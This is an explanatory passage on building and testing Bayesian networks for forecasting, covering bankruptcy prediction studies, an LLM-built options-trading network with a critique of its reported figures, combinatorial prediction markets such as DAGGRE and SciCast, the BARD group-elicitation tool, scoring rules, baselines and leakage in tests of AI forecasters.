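Company failures are common enough for researchers to learn from thousands of cases. *Using Bayesian Networks for Bankruptcy Prediction* (Sun and Shenoy, 2007) uses data on 890 listed US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1989 and 2002 and 6,937 that were active in those years. Its network is the simplest kind, naive Bayes, in which bankruptcy is the only parent of every predictor. Each predictor contributes one likelihood ratio, and the forecaster leaves out the ratio for any missing figure. This helps because failing companies often have gaps in their accounts.

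Sun and Shenoy started with 20 candidate predictors of bankruptcy and kept eight. Each of the eight had a correlation of at least 0.10 with bankruptcy and still added information when the researchers controlled for any related predictor. They included accounting ratios, stock-market data, the auditor's opinion and the failure rate in the company's industry. The researchers then tried dividing the continuous predictors into different numbers of bands, and two or three worked best. Performance declined with four or more, probably because the network was fitting noise in the data. An abstract from an earlier draft reports that performance improved up to four bands and then levelled off, so the best number may depend on details of the method.

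Sun and Shenoy tested the network on companies it had not trained on, but the test was somewhat too lenient because they had already used the whole sample, including those companies, to choose the predictors. They explain that repeating the selection for each of their ten training samples would have taken too long.

Naive Bayes can also count the same evidence twice, because it assumes that the predictors are independent once the forecaster knows whether the company will fail. Thirteen pairs among the eight predictors were correlated. Sun and Shenoy showed that each predictor in a pair adds information that the other doesn't provide, but not that the two are independent once the outcome is known. A network like this may still rank companies well by risk of failure, but its probabilities will often be too close to 0 or 100%.

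The prior should also match the companies being assessed. The researchers gathered all the bankruptcies they could identify but only 500 active companies a year, so 11.4% of their sample failed. Suppose that only 1% of a lender's customers fail, and that one customer's figures have a combined likelihood ratio of 8. That customer's chance of bankruptcy would be 51% using the sample's prior, but 7.5% using the lender's own.

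*A two-stage Bayesian network model for corporate bankruptcy prediction* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a larger dataset, covering 32,344 US companies from 1961 to 2018. Its network was more accurate than most of the other methods tested, but not a deep neural network. Lenders who have to explain their decisions might accept the lower accuracy, because they can trace the network's forecasts to particular predictors.

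Useful predictions do not always lead to better decisions. Zonneveldt, Korb and Nicholson (2010) built several networks to predict which applicants in a German data set would fail to repay a loan. When they measured the expected value of the loans, none of the networks did significantly better than granting every application.

### A new network for every trade

These examples each use one network for many forecasts. *A Hybrid Architecture for Options Wheel Strategy Decisions* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) describes a system in which a language model builds a new network for each trade.

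The system trades put options, which give the buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The trader sells a put with a fixed price 10% below the market and keeps the fee, called the premium. If the share stays above that price, the put expires worthless and she makes a profit. If the share falls below it, she may have to buy the share for more than it is worth, which is called assignment. She then holds the share and sells others the right to buy it from her, in a cycle traders call the wheel.

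For each decision, the language model GPT-4 receives the share's price, volatility and trend, the state of the market, and scores for the trader's stress and fear of missing out. It returns a list of nodes and arrows. The nodes typically include the market's direction, the fixed price, the chance of assignment and the result of the trade. Software checks the graph for loops and uses a standard one if GPT-4 keeps failing. The probabilities in the network's tables come from records of past trades, not from GPT-4, and ordinary inference software uses them to calculate the chances of a profit or a loss.

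Kuang and Lin compared the system with a fixed network that an expert designed, a language model making the decisions alone, a set of simple rules, and two funds. One tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology companies, and the other tracks the S&P 500. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each trade | 15.3% | 1.08 | 8.2% |
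| Fixed network | 11.2% | 0.67 | 18.9% |
| Simple rules | 9.8% | 0.52 | 22.1% |
| Language model alone | 8.7% | 0.45 | 28.3% |
| Nasdaq fund | 17.5% | 0.62 | 60.0% |
| S&P 500 fund | 11.3% | 0.55 | 55.0% |

On these figures, the system earned less than the Nasdaq fund but took much less risk, and it beat the fixed network on every measure. The rest of the paper gives several reasons to doubt the figures.

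Kuang and Lin write that they trained the system on data from 2007 to 2015, tuned it on data from 2016 to 2019, and took all their results from January 2020 to September 2025. But the yearly returns they list compound to 15.3% a year only if the training and tuning years are included. From 2020 onwards they compound to 25.8% a year, compared with 11.0% before. Trading systems usually do worse on new data than on the data used to build them, so returns more than twice as high on new data need an explanation.

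The 17.5% figure for the Nasdaq fund is also inconsistent with the fund's yearly returns in the same table, which end in 2024 and compound to 14.9%. The system's returns compound to 15.3% over those years, so on this evidence it slightly beat the fund. In the researchers' own test, the difference in monthly returns was not statistically significant (p = 0.147).

The main evidence for lower risk is the maximum drawdown of 8.2%. But Kuang and Lin report a drawdown of 18.3% in their description of the March 2020 crash. If the larger figure is right, the system was hardly safer than the fixed network, and its ratio of annual return to maximum drawdown falls from 1.87 to 0.84.

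The source of the probabilities is unclear too. According to the paper, past trades show that an aggressive put in a falling market has a 25% chance of assignment. But it also reports that none of the system's puts ended in assignment, so a table filled from those trades would put every chance of assignment at zero. The system avoided assignment by rolling, which means buying back a threatened put and selling a later one. Buying back a put after a fall usually costs more than the premium it earned, so the system could still lose money without any assignments. Without them, it also never reached the second half of the wheel.

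The system had fewer trades to learn from than the stated 8,919. That total is the sum of 1,563 puts sold, 5,803 rolls and 1,553 expiries, so it counts a put's sale and its expiry as two trades. The system fills its probability tables from about one year of trades at a time, which would contain about 83 new puts on average. A node with three parents of three states each has a table with 27 rows, or about three new puts per row.

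Hindsight may explain some of the strong results after 2019. Kuang and Lin used only earlier trades to fill the tables, but the version of GPT-4 that drew the graphs dates from June 2023. Its training data probably covered much of the test period, including the crash of 2020 and the boom of 2021, when the system's reported return was 45.9%. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies of language models in trading, lists this kind of leakage among the field's problems. The choice of shares may also have helped, since they included Nvidia, Amazon and Tesla, and few traders in 2007 could have known how well those companies would do.

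The paper's main idea is that a new graph for each trade works better than a fixed one. Its limitations section says that the researchers did not compare the language model's graphs with random or expert ones, but an appendix reports such a comparison. Trading with the language model's graphs returned 15.3% a year, compared with 11.5% for a fixed template and 9.2% for random graphs. The appendix also describes an expert's graph but gives no result for it.

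The 15.3% return came from the best of 1,000 graphs from the language model and the 9.2% from the best of 1,000 random graphs, while the fixed template was tried only once. Picking the best graph after seeing the results favors lucky ones. In another test, returns from different versions of the language model's graphs had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If the returns were normally distributed with that spread, the best of 1,000 would be about 2.6 points above the average. A typical graph would then have returned about 12.7%, not much more than the fixed template.

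## Combining many forecasters in one network

One person rarely knows enough to fill in a whole network. An oil analyst may be a good judge of supply shocks, and a fund manager of how shares react to them. Each could fill in every table and average the results with the other's, but averaging has an odd side effect. Suppose two colleagues agree that the defaults of two bonds are unrelated. One gives each bond a 5% chance of default and the other gives each 25%. The average is 15% for each bond and (0.05² + 0.25²) / 2, or 3.25%, for both together. Two unrelated bonds with a 15% chance each would both default only 2.25% of the time, so the average contains a dependence that neither colleague believes in. (It does have a meaning: if one bond defaults, the pessimist is more likely to be right about the other.)

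Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, cites a theorem by Pennock and Wellman showing that no way of combining people's beliefs can preserve every independence in a Bayesian network and also meet a few reasonable conditions, such as not simply adopting one person's view.

A group can work on one network instead of averaging several. In a combinatorial prediction market, traders change the network's probabilities by betting on them. In structured group elicitation, a small group builds the network in rounds of private work and discussion.

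### One trade

Most prediction markets treat each event separately. A combinatorial market also takes bets on conditional probabilities and on combinations of events. Even the four events in the running example allow 104 conditional probabilities, and a trader with an opinion on one of them might wait a long time for someone to take the other side of the bet. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed to solve this with an automated market maker, which is software that accepts any trade at a price set by a formula. An automated market maker seems to help ordinary markets too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that a market with one was more accurate than a market that matched buyers with sellers, most clearly when there were few traders.

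The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader changes a probability, and once the outcome is known, her account changes by

b × ln(new probability of that outcome / old probability of that outcome)

The operator chooses b, and a larger b makes probabilities more expensive to move. Suppose b is 100 points and a trader thinks the network understates how badly shares would react to an oil shock. She moves P(M | S) from 39.2% to 50%:

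| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Change in her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock and fall in shares | 3.9% | 5.0% | +24.3 |
| Shock, no fall | 6.1% | 5.0% | −19.6 |
| No shock, fall in shares | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0 |
| No shock, no fall | 80.7% | 80.7% | 0 |

Her trade raises the overall chance of a fall from 13.2% to 14.3% and leaves the chance of a shock at 10%. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, note that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule that always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged. Someone who understands shares can therefore trade on them without forecasting oil.

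If a second trader moves the probability back to 39.2%, her gains and losses are the opposite of the first trader's, so the two cancel out. The operator pays only for the difference between the starting and final probabilities.

The rule rewards traders for reporting what they believe. If the first trader believes 50%, she expects to gain 2.4 points if there is a shock, and she would expect to gain less by stopping at 45% or going on to 55%. But the chance of a shock is only 10%, so her expected gain in January is just 0.24 points. A trader who believed the chance of the shock itself was 20%, and moved it there from 10%, would expect to gain 4.4 points. So people competing for points have little reason to study what follows a rare event.

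### Updating the probabilities and the accounts

After each trade, the software has to recalculate every probability in the network. It also has to calculate how much each trader could lose, so that nobody bets more than she has. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) showed how to do both with a junction tree, which groups the nodes into overlapping clusters.

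In the running example, the trade concerns the cluster {S, H, M}. The software multiplies the entries with a shock and a fall by 0.50 / 0.392 (about 1.28), and those with a shock but no fall by 0.50 / 0.608 (about 0.82). It then passes a message to the other cluster, {S, I, H}. This update is Jeffrey's rule for imposing a new probability, applied to a conditional probability.

The trade also raises the chance of a rate rise after an oil shock from 46% to 48.3%, which the trader may not have intended. This happens because the trade makes a fall in shares after a shock more likely, and such a fall is a sign of a rate rise. When inflation is high, a rate rise now has a 71.9% chance with a shock and 70% without one. These two chances had to be equal in the original diagram, so the trade has in effect added a weak arrow from S to H.

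*Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) proves that even a very basic set of trades can preserve a network's structure only if the graph is "decomposable". In the running example, this would require an arrow between S and H, the two parents of M. The trader can avoid the side effect by trading directly on the table entries. If she adds 10.8 points to the chance of a fall in both rows with a shock, P(M | S) rises to 50% and the chance of a rate rise does not change.

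The accounts are harder to manage because a trader's balance depends on what happens. If she began with 100 points, she now has 124.3 if a shock and a fall both occur, 80.4 if a shock occurs without a fall, and 100 otherwise. Suppose she also lowers the chance of a fall without a shock from 10.3% to 8%. She would lose 25.1 points on this bet if a fall occurred without a shock. A simple system would set aside 19.6 points for the first bet and 25.1 for the second, or about 45 in all. But she can't lose both bets, because she loses the first only if there is a shock and the second only if there isn't. She therefore needs to set aside only 25.1 points and can use the rest for other trades.

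With hundreds of events, the software can't check every combination to find a trader's worst case. Sun and colleagues solve this by using the form of the logarithmic rule. Each trade changes a trader's assets by b times the logarithm of the ratio by which it changes the probabilities, so the software can store her assets in the same clusters as the probabilities. It then passes messages between clusters as usual, except that each message carries the smallest value instead of a sum. From the result, a trader can see in advance how far she can move a probability. With 100 points and no earlier bets, she could have moved P(M | S) anywhere between 14.4% and 77.6%.

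Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with two traders, Joe and Amy, who start with 10 units each in a market on three events. Joe raises the probability of one event from 65% to 80%. Amy then changes a conditional probability that connects the other two events, which raises the probability of Joe's event to 85% although she never traded on it. Joe's next bet is so large that the worst outcome would leave him with only about 0.7 units.

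The method was fast enough for a moderately busy market. In a simulation with 100 traders and a network of 37 nodes, the software rejected 1.2% of trades when two arrived each minute and 14.3% when 30 did, because it was still processing earlier ones. Laskey and colleagues later made the accounts smaller by recording only the events on which each person had traded. In simulated tournaments, the older method took on average about eight times as long as the best version of the new one and used six times as much memory.

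A trader may also want to connect two events that the network treats as unrelated. SciCast, the larger of two public markets that used these methods, let traders add arrows, but required a bigger bet if the arrow would slow the calculations. Removing an arrow is harder, because someone would have to set the probabilities so that the events are exactly independent, and nobody profits from doing so, but SciCast's operators never had to remove one.

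### DAGGRE and SciCast

A team based at George Mason University ran both markets with money from IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services.

| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | World events | Science and technology |
| Period | October 2011 to May 2013 | From November 2013 into 2015 |
| Participants | More than 3,000 | About 10,000 |
| Questions | About 100 open at a time | About 1,200, of which 619 were settled |
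| Forecasts per day | About 80 | About 240 |

IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, the plan for the programme behind SciCast, called for conditional forecasts from about 10,000 experts on about 1,000 events a year. SciCast attracted enough people, but they averaged only about 13 forecasts each. On a typical day in DAGGRE, about 20 people traded.

SciCast's average of 108 forecasts per question is very little activity for a network. Laskey and colleagues show a group of 18 related SciCast questions, on subjects such as Arctic ice and sardine stocks, whose Bayesian network needs about 1,500 probabilities. At the average rate, the group would have received about 1,950 forecasts, or about 1.3 for each probability if traders had spread them evenly. Traders probably concentrated on the simple, unconditional questions, but neither Laskey and colleagues nor Twardy reports how many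 of the forecasts were conditional.

Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report that in *SciCast*, small payments for activity produced large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The team then offered prizes for accuracy over four months, with $2,250 for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135.

There is little evidence on accuracy. Later writers say DAGGRE was about 38% more accurate than a baseline system on more than 400 questions, citing *Combinatorial prediction markets for fusing information from distributed experts and models* (Laskey, Hanson and Twardy, 2015). Even if that baseline was a plain average of people's forecasts, the figure cannot show that conditional trading helped, because DAGGRE was an ordinary market until October 2012 and offered conditional trades only in its last eight months.

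For SciCast, Twardy gives an average error of 0.3, or 0.1 with prizes, on a scale where tossing a coin scores 0.5. This looks like the Brier score added over both outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which gives scores twice as large as the version used so far. A coin is easy to beat. If a fifth of the questions had turned out "yes", someone who answered 20% every time would have scored 0.32, almost as well as the market without prizes. The improvement with prizes is large, but some of it could have come from easier questions or from forecasts made closer to the outcome.

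### BARD

BARD, short for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, is online software that helps small groups build a network together. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (*BARD*, 2020) developed it, initially under CREATE, an IARPA programme to improve analysts' reasoning. BARD is meant for people who have never used a Bayesian network, and its training takes about four hours.

In Delphi, an older method for group judgment, participants answer anonymously and alone, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. A review that Nicholson and colleagues cite found that Delphi generally outperformed free discussion on short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities.

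A BARD group working on the running example would go through six steps: list the hypotheses and evidence, choose the events, draw the arrows, fill in the tables, try out scenarios such as an oil shock without a rate rise, and write a report. At each step, members work alone first and can see the others' attempts only after sharing their own. A facilitator then produces a group version by combining several people's work or adopting one person's. Members appear under pseudonyms, so a junior economist can question the chief economist's arrows without either knowing who the other is.

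BARD is less strict than traditional Delphi because members see one another's work directly instead of waiting for a summary, and can move on to the next step when they like. This saves time, but Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that the looser process may bring back some of the biases Delphi is meant to prevent, such as anchoring on someone else's answer.

Groups should also check for gaps in their tables, because BARD fills them with equal probabilities. If nobody entered a figure for the oil shock, the software would use 50% instead of 10%, and the forecast for shares would rise from 13.2% to 24.7%.

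BARD's developers ran two experiments. The first tested a version for individuals on three probability problems, each designed to lead people into a particular fallacy. Twenty-nine people used BARD, while 30 others received general training in good reasoning and wrote their reports with ordinary office software. Raters marked the reports against a list of correct points, without knowing which method each person had used. The BARD users did substantially better, both overall and on the numerical questions alone.

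The second experiment lasted five weeks and tested groups of up to eight analysts plus a facilitator, all using BARD. The controls worked alone with Google's online office tools and pen-and-paper techniques for probability problems. New information arrived partway through two of the three problems. The BARD groups scored significantly higher on all three, but the controls might have done worse because they worked alone. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they lacked the resources for a third set of participants, working in groups without BARD.

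Controls also dropped out at a higher rate. Of the 198 people who started in BARD groups, 145 took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 controls. People in groups of nine shared a report, so the 145 participants' results were not independent, and there may have been as few as 16 or so group reports on each problem.

Nicholson and colleagues describe the advantage as substantial in the first experiment and significant in the second, but give no effect sizes, so a forecaster can't tell whether BARD is worth four hours of training.

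The problems also had known answers. In a BARD training problem of this kind, a swimmer fails two drug tests, and the text gives the share of swimmers who cheat (1%) and the tests' error rates. The probability that she cheated rises to 32.4% after the first test and 95.8% after the second, then drops to 49.2% when solvers learn that she was taking a medicine that can trigger a positive result.

Even this answer assumes that the medicine gives an innocent athlete a 10% chance of failing each test, independently of the other. If the medicine affected both of an athlete's samples in the same way, the second test would add no information and the probability of guilt would be about 9%. In a real forecast, the group has to find the error rates and the relevant events for itself. The experiments show that BARD helps people reason correctly from information they already have, but not that it helps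 them choose the right information.

### Which method suits which question

A market needs many traders and events that a public source will settle, preferably soon. It therefore can't be used for unobserved hypotheses, which no public source will settle. It suits a long list of questions on which news arrives every day, since whoever sees the news first can correct the probabilities at once. A structured group suits a single important question with a handful of experts, particularly if the event has no precedent or decision makers want written reasons.

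A small group could also draw the arrows and fill in the tables, which a market would then update. Market makers commonly start with equal probabilities, which limits the operator's maximum loss. In the running example with b = 100, the operator could lose at most 277 points from an equal start, but 621 from the forecaster's tables if one of the combinations she considers least likely occurred. If her tables were roughly right, the operator would still lose less on average by starting from them, because traders would have fewer errors to profit from.

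Forecasters lack a fair test of either method on real events. To test markets, researchers would put the same questions to an ordinary market, a combinatorial one and a group whose forecasts they simply average. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009) compared similar methods in the laboratory, in one case with just three people and three yes-or-no variables. To test BARD, researchers would ask groups to forecast events such as next year's rate decisions, with and without the software, and would score the probabilities once the outcomes were known.

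## Testing whether the network forecasts well

A network can calculate its probabilities correctly and still forecast badly, so the forecaster has to compare its forecasts with what happens. She should record them before anyone knows the outcomes, score them afterwards, and check whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Fixing the forecasts in advance

In the running example, the forecaster would file her definitions, nine table entries and four overall probabilities in January, then add a dated record each time she enters evidence. She should also decide beforehand which records she will score, such as those from the first day of each quarter. Otherwise, she could pick dates when she happened to be right. If she changes a table in June, she should keep scoring the January version alongside the new one to learn whether the change helped.

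*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that collects questions from prediction markets and asks language models for probabilities at scheduled times before the outcome. Every model gets the same news and market prices, so none can score higher by finding better news. By October 2025, the test covered 1,367 settled events.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The forecast of 13.2% has a Brier score (its squared error) of 0.132², or 0.017, if shares don't fall, and 0.868², or 0.753, if they do. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and on average a forecaster does best on both by reporting what she believes.

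The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a fall in share prices a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and prices then fall. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave the fall no chance would have an infinite logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore a useful check on very small probabilities in a network about crises, though one bad miss can dominate the average.

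The logarithmic score has another advantage for networks. Because the product rule multiplies table entries, the score for a whole year is the sum of one score per node. Suppose a year brings no oil shock, high inflation, a rate rise and no fall in shares:

| Node | What happened | Probability in the table | Logarithmic score | Average score if the table is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | No shock | 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
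| I | High inflation | 15% | 1.90 | 0.45 |
| H | Rate rise | 70% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| M | No fall | 80% | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The year's score is about 2.6, compared with an average of 1.5 if all the tables are right, and the inflation table accounts for almost three-quarters of it. One such year is weak evidence against that table, but if inflation scored badly year after year, the forecaster would know to revise it.

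### Calibration and its limits

To check calibration, the forecaster groups similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. Suppose she has made 40 forecasts between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%. If her forecasts are well calibrated, about six of the events should have happened, and anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and frequency across the groups, weighted by the number of forecasts in each.

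A network needs more than good calibration to forecast well. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a market that puts every sports team's chance of winning at 50%. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will win. A market that gave one team in each game a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly less calibrated but far more useful. The Brier score reflects this difference, at 0.25 for the first market and 0.01 for the second.

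The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate years when the event is likely from years when it isn't. For the fall in shares, uncertainty is 0.114. Once the forecaster knows whether the oil shock and the rate rise have happened, her forecasts range from 8% to 50%, but their resolution is only 0.010 because she forecasts 8% in most years. Even if every table is right, her Brier score can't average less than 0.104.

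### What to compare the network with

A Brier score of 0.104 sounds good until the forecaster learns that she could have scored 0.114 by giving the same number every year. The table shows the average scores for M if her tables are right:

| Forecast of a fall in shares | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every year | 0.250 |
| 20% every year | 0.119 |
| 13.2% every year (the base rate) | 0.114 |
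| The network, once the oil shock is known | 0.107 |
| The network, once the shock and the rate rise are known | 0.104 |

The first test is whether the network forecasts better than the base rate, which can be surprisingly hard to beat. The Forecasting Collaborative found that social scientists' forecasts were on average no better than historical averages, random walks or linear regressions (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023).

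The second baseline is a simple regression, which in this example predicts a fall in shares from past oil output and interest rates. It uses much the same information as the network but requires no graph.

The forecaster should also compare her network with a copy that has the same four overall probabilities but no arrows. In January, both versions put the chance of a fall in shares at 13.2%, so January forecasts of shares can't show whether the arrows help. She has to compare the versions after evidence has arrived, or score the probabilities they give to the whole combination of outcomes, which differ from the start.

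The hardest baseline to beat is usually a market or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI and human forecasters. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms, and most entrants see the market price or crowd forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantaged entrants, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw one from ten days earlier. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

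The same analysis shows how much of a score can come from the market price. It uses the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A forecaster who enters a market price in her network as evidence should therefore compare her results with that price alone.

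All these comparisons have to use the same questions, because a forecaster who answers easy questions can score better than a more skilled one who answers hard questions. In Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose the forecaster says 13.2% and her colleague says 20%, and she is right. The number of comparable events needed to put the colleague's figure two standard errors from the true rate is

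n = 2² × 0.132 × 0.868 / (0.20 − 0.132)² = 99

With one forecast a year, this would take about a century. Even then, the observed rate would fall within two standard errors of 20% about half the time by chance.

It takes even longer to show that the arrows help to forecast shares. If the tables are exactly right and each year is independent, the network's average advantage over the base rate in logarithmic score reaches two standard errors after about 260 years. This assumes that the forecaster always knows whether the shock and the rate rise have happened before she forecasts shares. If she instead scores the combination of all four events, about 45 years are enough, because each year also tests the links from oil to inflation and from inflation to rates, which are stronger. She should therefore score every node, even if her readers care only about shares.

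She can collect cases faster by using shorter periods or more countries, but these cases are rarely independent. Suppose she runs similar networks for ten countries whose share indices tend to fall together, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula used earlier for repeated news reports gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent countries. Ten years of forecasts would then count as about 18 independent cases instead of 100.

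Scores for conditional forecasts accumulate even more slowly, because a forecaster can score a row of a table only when its condition occurs. For example, she can score the row for an oil shock and a rate rise in only about three years out of 60.

### Leakage in tests on past events

It is tempting to avoid the wait by testing the network on the past. The danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date gets into the test. This can happen in several ways:

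- A language model may have read about the outcome in its training data, as GPT-4 probably had in the options-trading test.
- A search for old news may return a page that someone updated later.
- A database may contain revised figures. If the statistics office first put June inflation at 3.9% and later revised it to 4.1%, the test would enter high inflation as evidence that nobody had at the time.
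- The person who builds the network may remember what happened. Anyone modelling the oil price of 1990 today would include an invasion and a boycott, which ARCO's planners did not.

A little leakage can produce a large apparent gain. If the outcome leaked in 5% of cases and the forecaster predicted those cases perfectly, her Brier score for shares would improve by about 0.006, more than half of what she could gain by knowing about both the shock and the rate rise.

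Murphy used four defences to keep later information out of a test on questions from late 2025. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, a language model removed results that seemed to contain later information, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the software blocked the sites that would settle the questions. A second model still found later information in about 1.5% of the remaining search results.

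For this reason, many forecasters trust only live tests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), most claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters came from tests on questions already settled, and nobody had reliably reproduced the results on future events. A test on past events is still useful for finding mistakes in a network, but the forecaster shouldn't quote the score as evidence of how well the network will forecast.

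### A football network against the bookmakers

Sport avoids both problems because results arrive every week and bookmakers publish odds on every match. In 2012, Anthony Constantinou, Norman Fenton and Martin Neil reported on pi-football, a Bayesian network for the English Premier League. They published its forecasts online before each of the 380 matches in the 2010–11 season.

The network combined past results with judgments about factors such as form, fatigue and motivation. These judgments made its forecasts as accurate as the bookmakers'. The researchers also simulated bets on outcomes whose forecast probability was at least five percentage points higher than the odds implied, and the bets made a profit.

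The first result is good evidence that judgment can improve a network, since the researchers fixed the forecasts in advance and used a demanding baseline. The profit is weaker evidence. The profit on 100 equal bets at even odds has a standard error of 10% of the total staked, so one profitable season may be luck.

The researchers measured accuracy by the ranked probability score, which suits any node with ordered states. It compares cumulative probabilities, so that a forecast gets some credit for being close. Suppose a central bank raises rates after a forecaster gave a rise 50%, no change 30% and a cut 20%. Her score is

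((1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.8)²) / 2 = 0.145

If she had put 20% on no change and 30% on a cut, she would have scored 0.170, which is worse. Both forecasts would get the same ordinary Brier score.

### Bayes' rule against updating in words

Language models can now read the news and revise a forecast without explicit calculation. Murphy tested on 80 questions whether Bayes' rule would improve these revisions, replaying the same search results for each method.

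In the ordinary version, the model kept a written summary of the evidence for and against, along with a probability, and revised both after each search. In the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. Software added 0.5 to each rating, took their ratio as the likelihood ratio, and raised it to a power α to allow for overlapping evidence.

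For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5 / 3.5, or 2.4. This would raise a forecast from 13.2% to 26.9%. With α = 0.35, the ratio shrinks to 1.36 and the forecast rises only to 17.1%.

| Method | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only (the market price or 50%) | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Bayes' rule, rating each result without the earlier evidence | 63.1 | 0.136 |
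| Bayes' rule, best version | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Updating in words | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The best explicit version shortened each search result and showed the model its earlier evidence before asking for the ratings. Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured Bayes' rule, but updating in words still did much better.

The ratings were probably the weak point, since Bayes' rule gives correct answers when the likelihoods are correct. When the model rated each result without seeing the earlier evidence, the best α was only 0.05, which means giving almost no weight to the evidence it found. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was even worse, because its answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. A forecaster who takes likelihood ratios from a language model should at least check that each one moves the forecast in a sensible direction.

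This experiment tested sequential updating on one question at a time, not a full network. It had no arrows between different events and no tables that someone had checked beforehand, so it can't show whether a network would help with several related events.

Some structure did help. In a larger test on 400 questions, keeping the written summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, though GPT-5.4 did not improve.

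### CHAIN and BayesAgent

*CHAIN*, the September 2026 method, comes closer to a network. It averages a language model's own forecast with an estimate from causal links. To calculate that estimate, its software drops causal chains that mostly repeat stronger ones and combines the rest by noisy-OR, separately for and against the event. The table shows average results on four sets of questions. "Best baseline" means the lowest figure among 13 other methods on each measure.

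| Model | ECE: direct answer | ECE: best baseline | ECE: *CHAIN* | Brier: direct answer | Brier: best baseline | Brier: *CHAIN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 15.0% | 10.2% | 0.269 | 0.244 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.7% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 0.254 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.3% | 13.6% | 10.5% | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.179 |

The improvement is large and consistent across the three models. The noisy-OR step contributed a modest part of it. With DeepSeek-V3 on eight sets of questions, removing that step raised the average calibration error from 8.1% to 10.4% and the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.208.

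But the baselines were weak. Several had Brier scores above 0.25, which is worse than answering 50% to every question, and none was a market price or a crowd forecast, although some of the questions came from Polymarket and Metaculus. The three models were also far behind the best ones available in September 2026. A stronger model might already make the corrections that *CHAIN* adds.

The calibration errors are hard to interpret too. The reported accuracies imply about 128 questions in each set. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 128 forecasts evenly over ten groups, chance alone would give her a calibration error of about 9%. *CHAIN*'s forecasts may therefore be better calibrated than the figures suggest, and differences of a few points on one set of questions could easily be due to chance.

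BayesAgent (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model construct an explicit graphical model in words, and Murphy cites it as the alternative to his own approach. BayesAgent is a general method for reasoning under uncertainty, so a forecaster would still have to test it on future events against the baselines above.

### The present standard

A network now has to compete with very good forecasts that use no explicit graph. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still outperformed the best language models on ForecastBench. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked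 above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts all came from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation. The firm sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation.

In a newer test, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems forecast the same live questions on Metaculus (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.935), down from 20 points a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus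 Cup, an open tournament.

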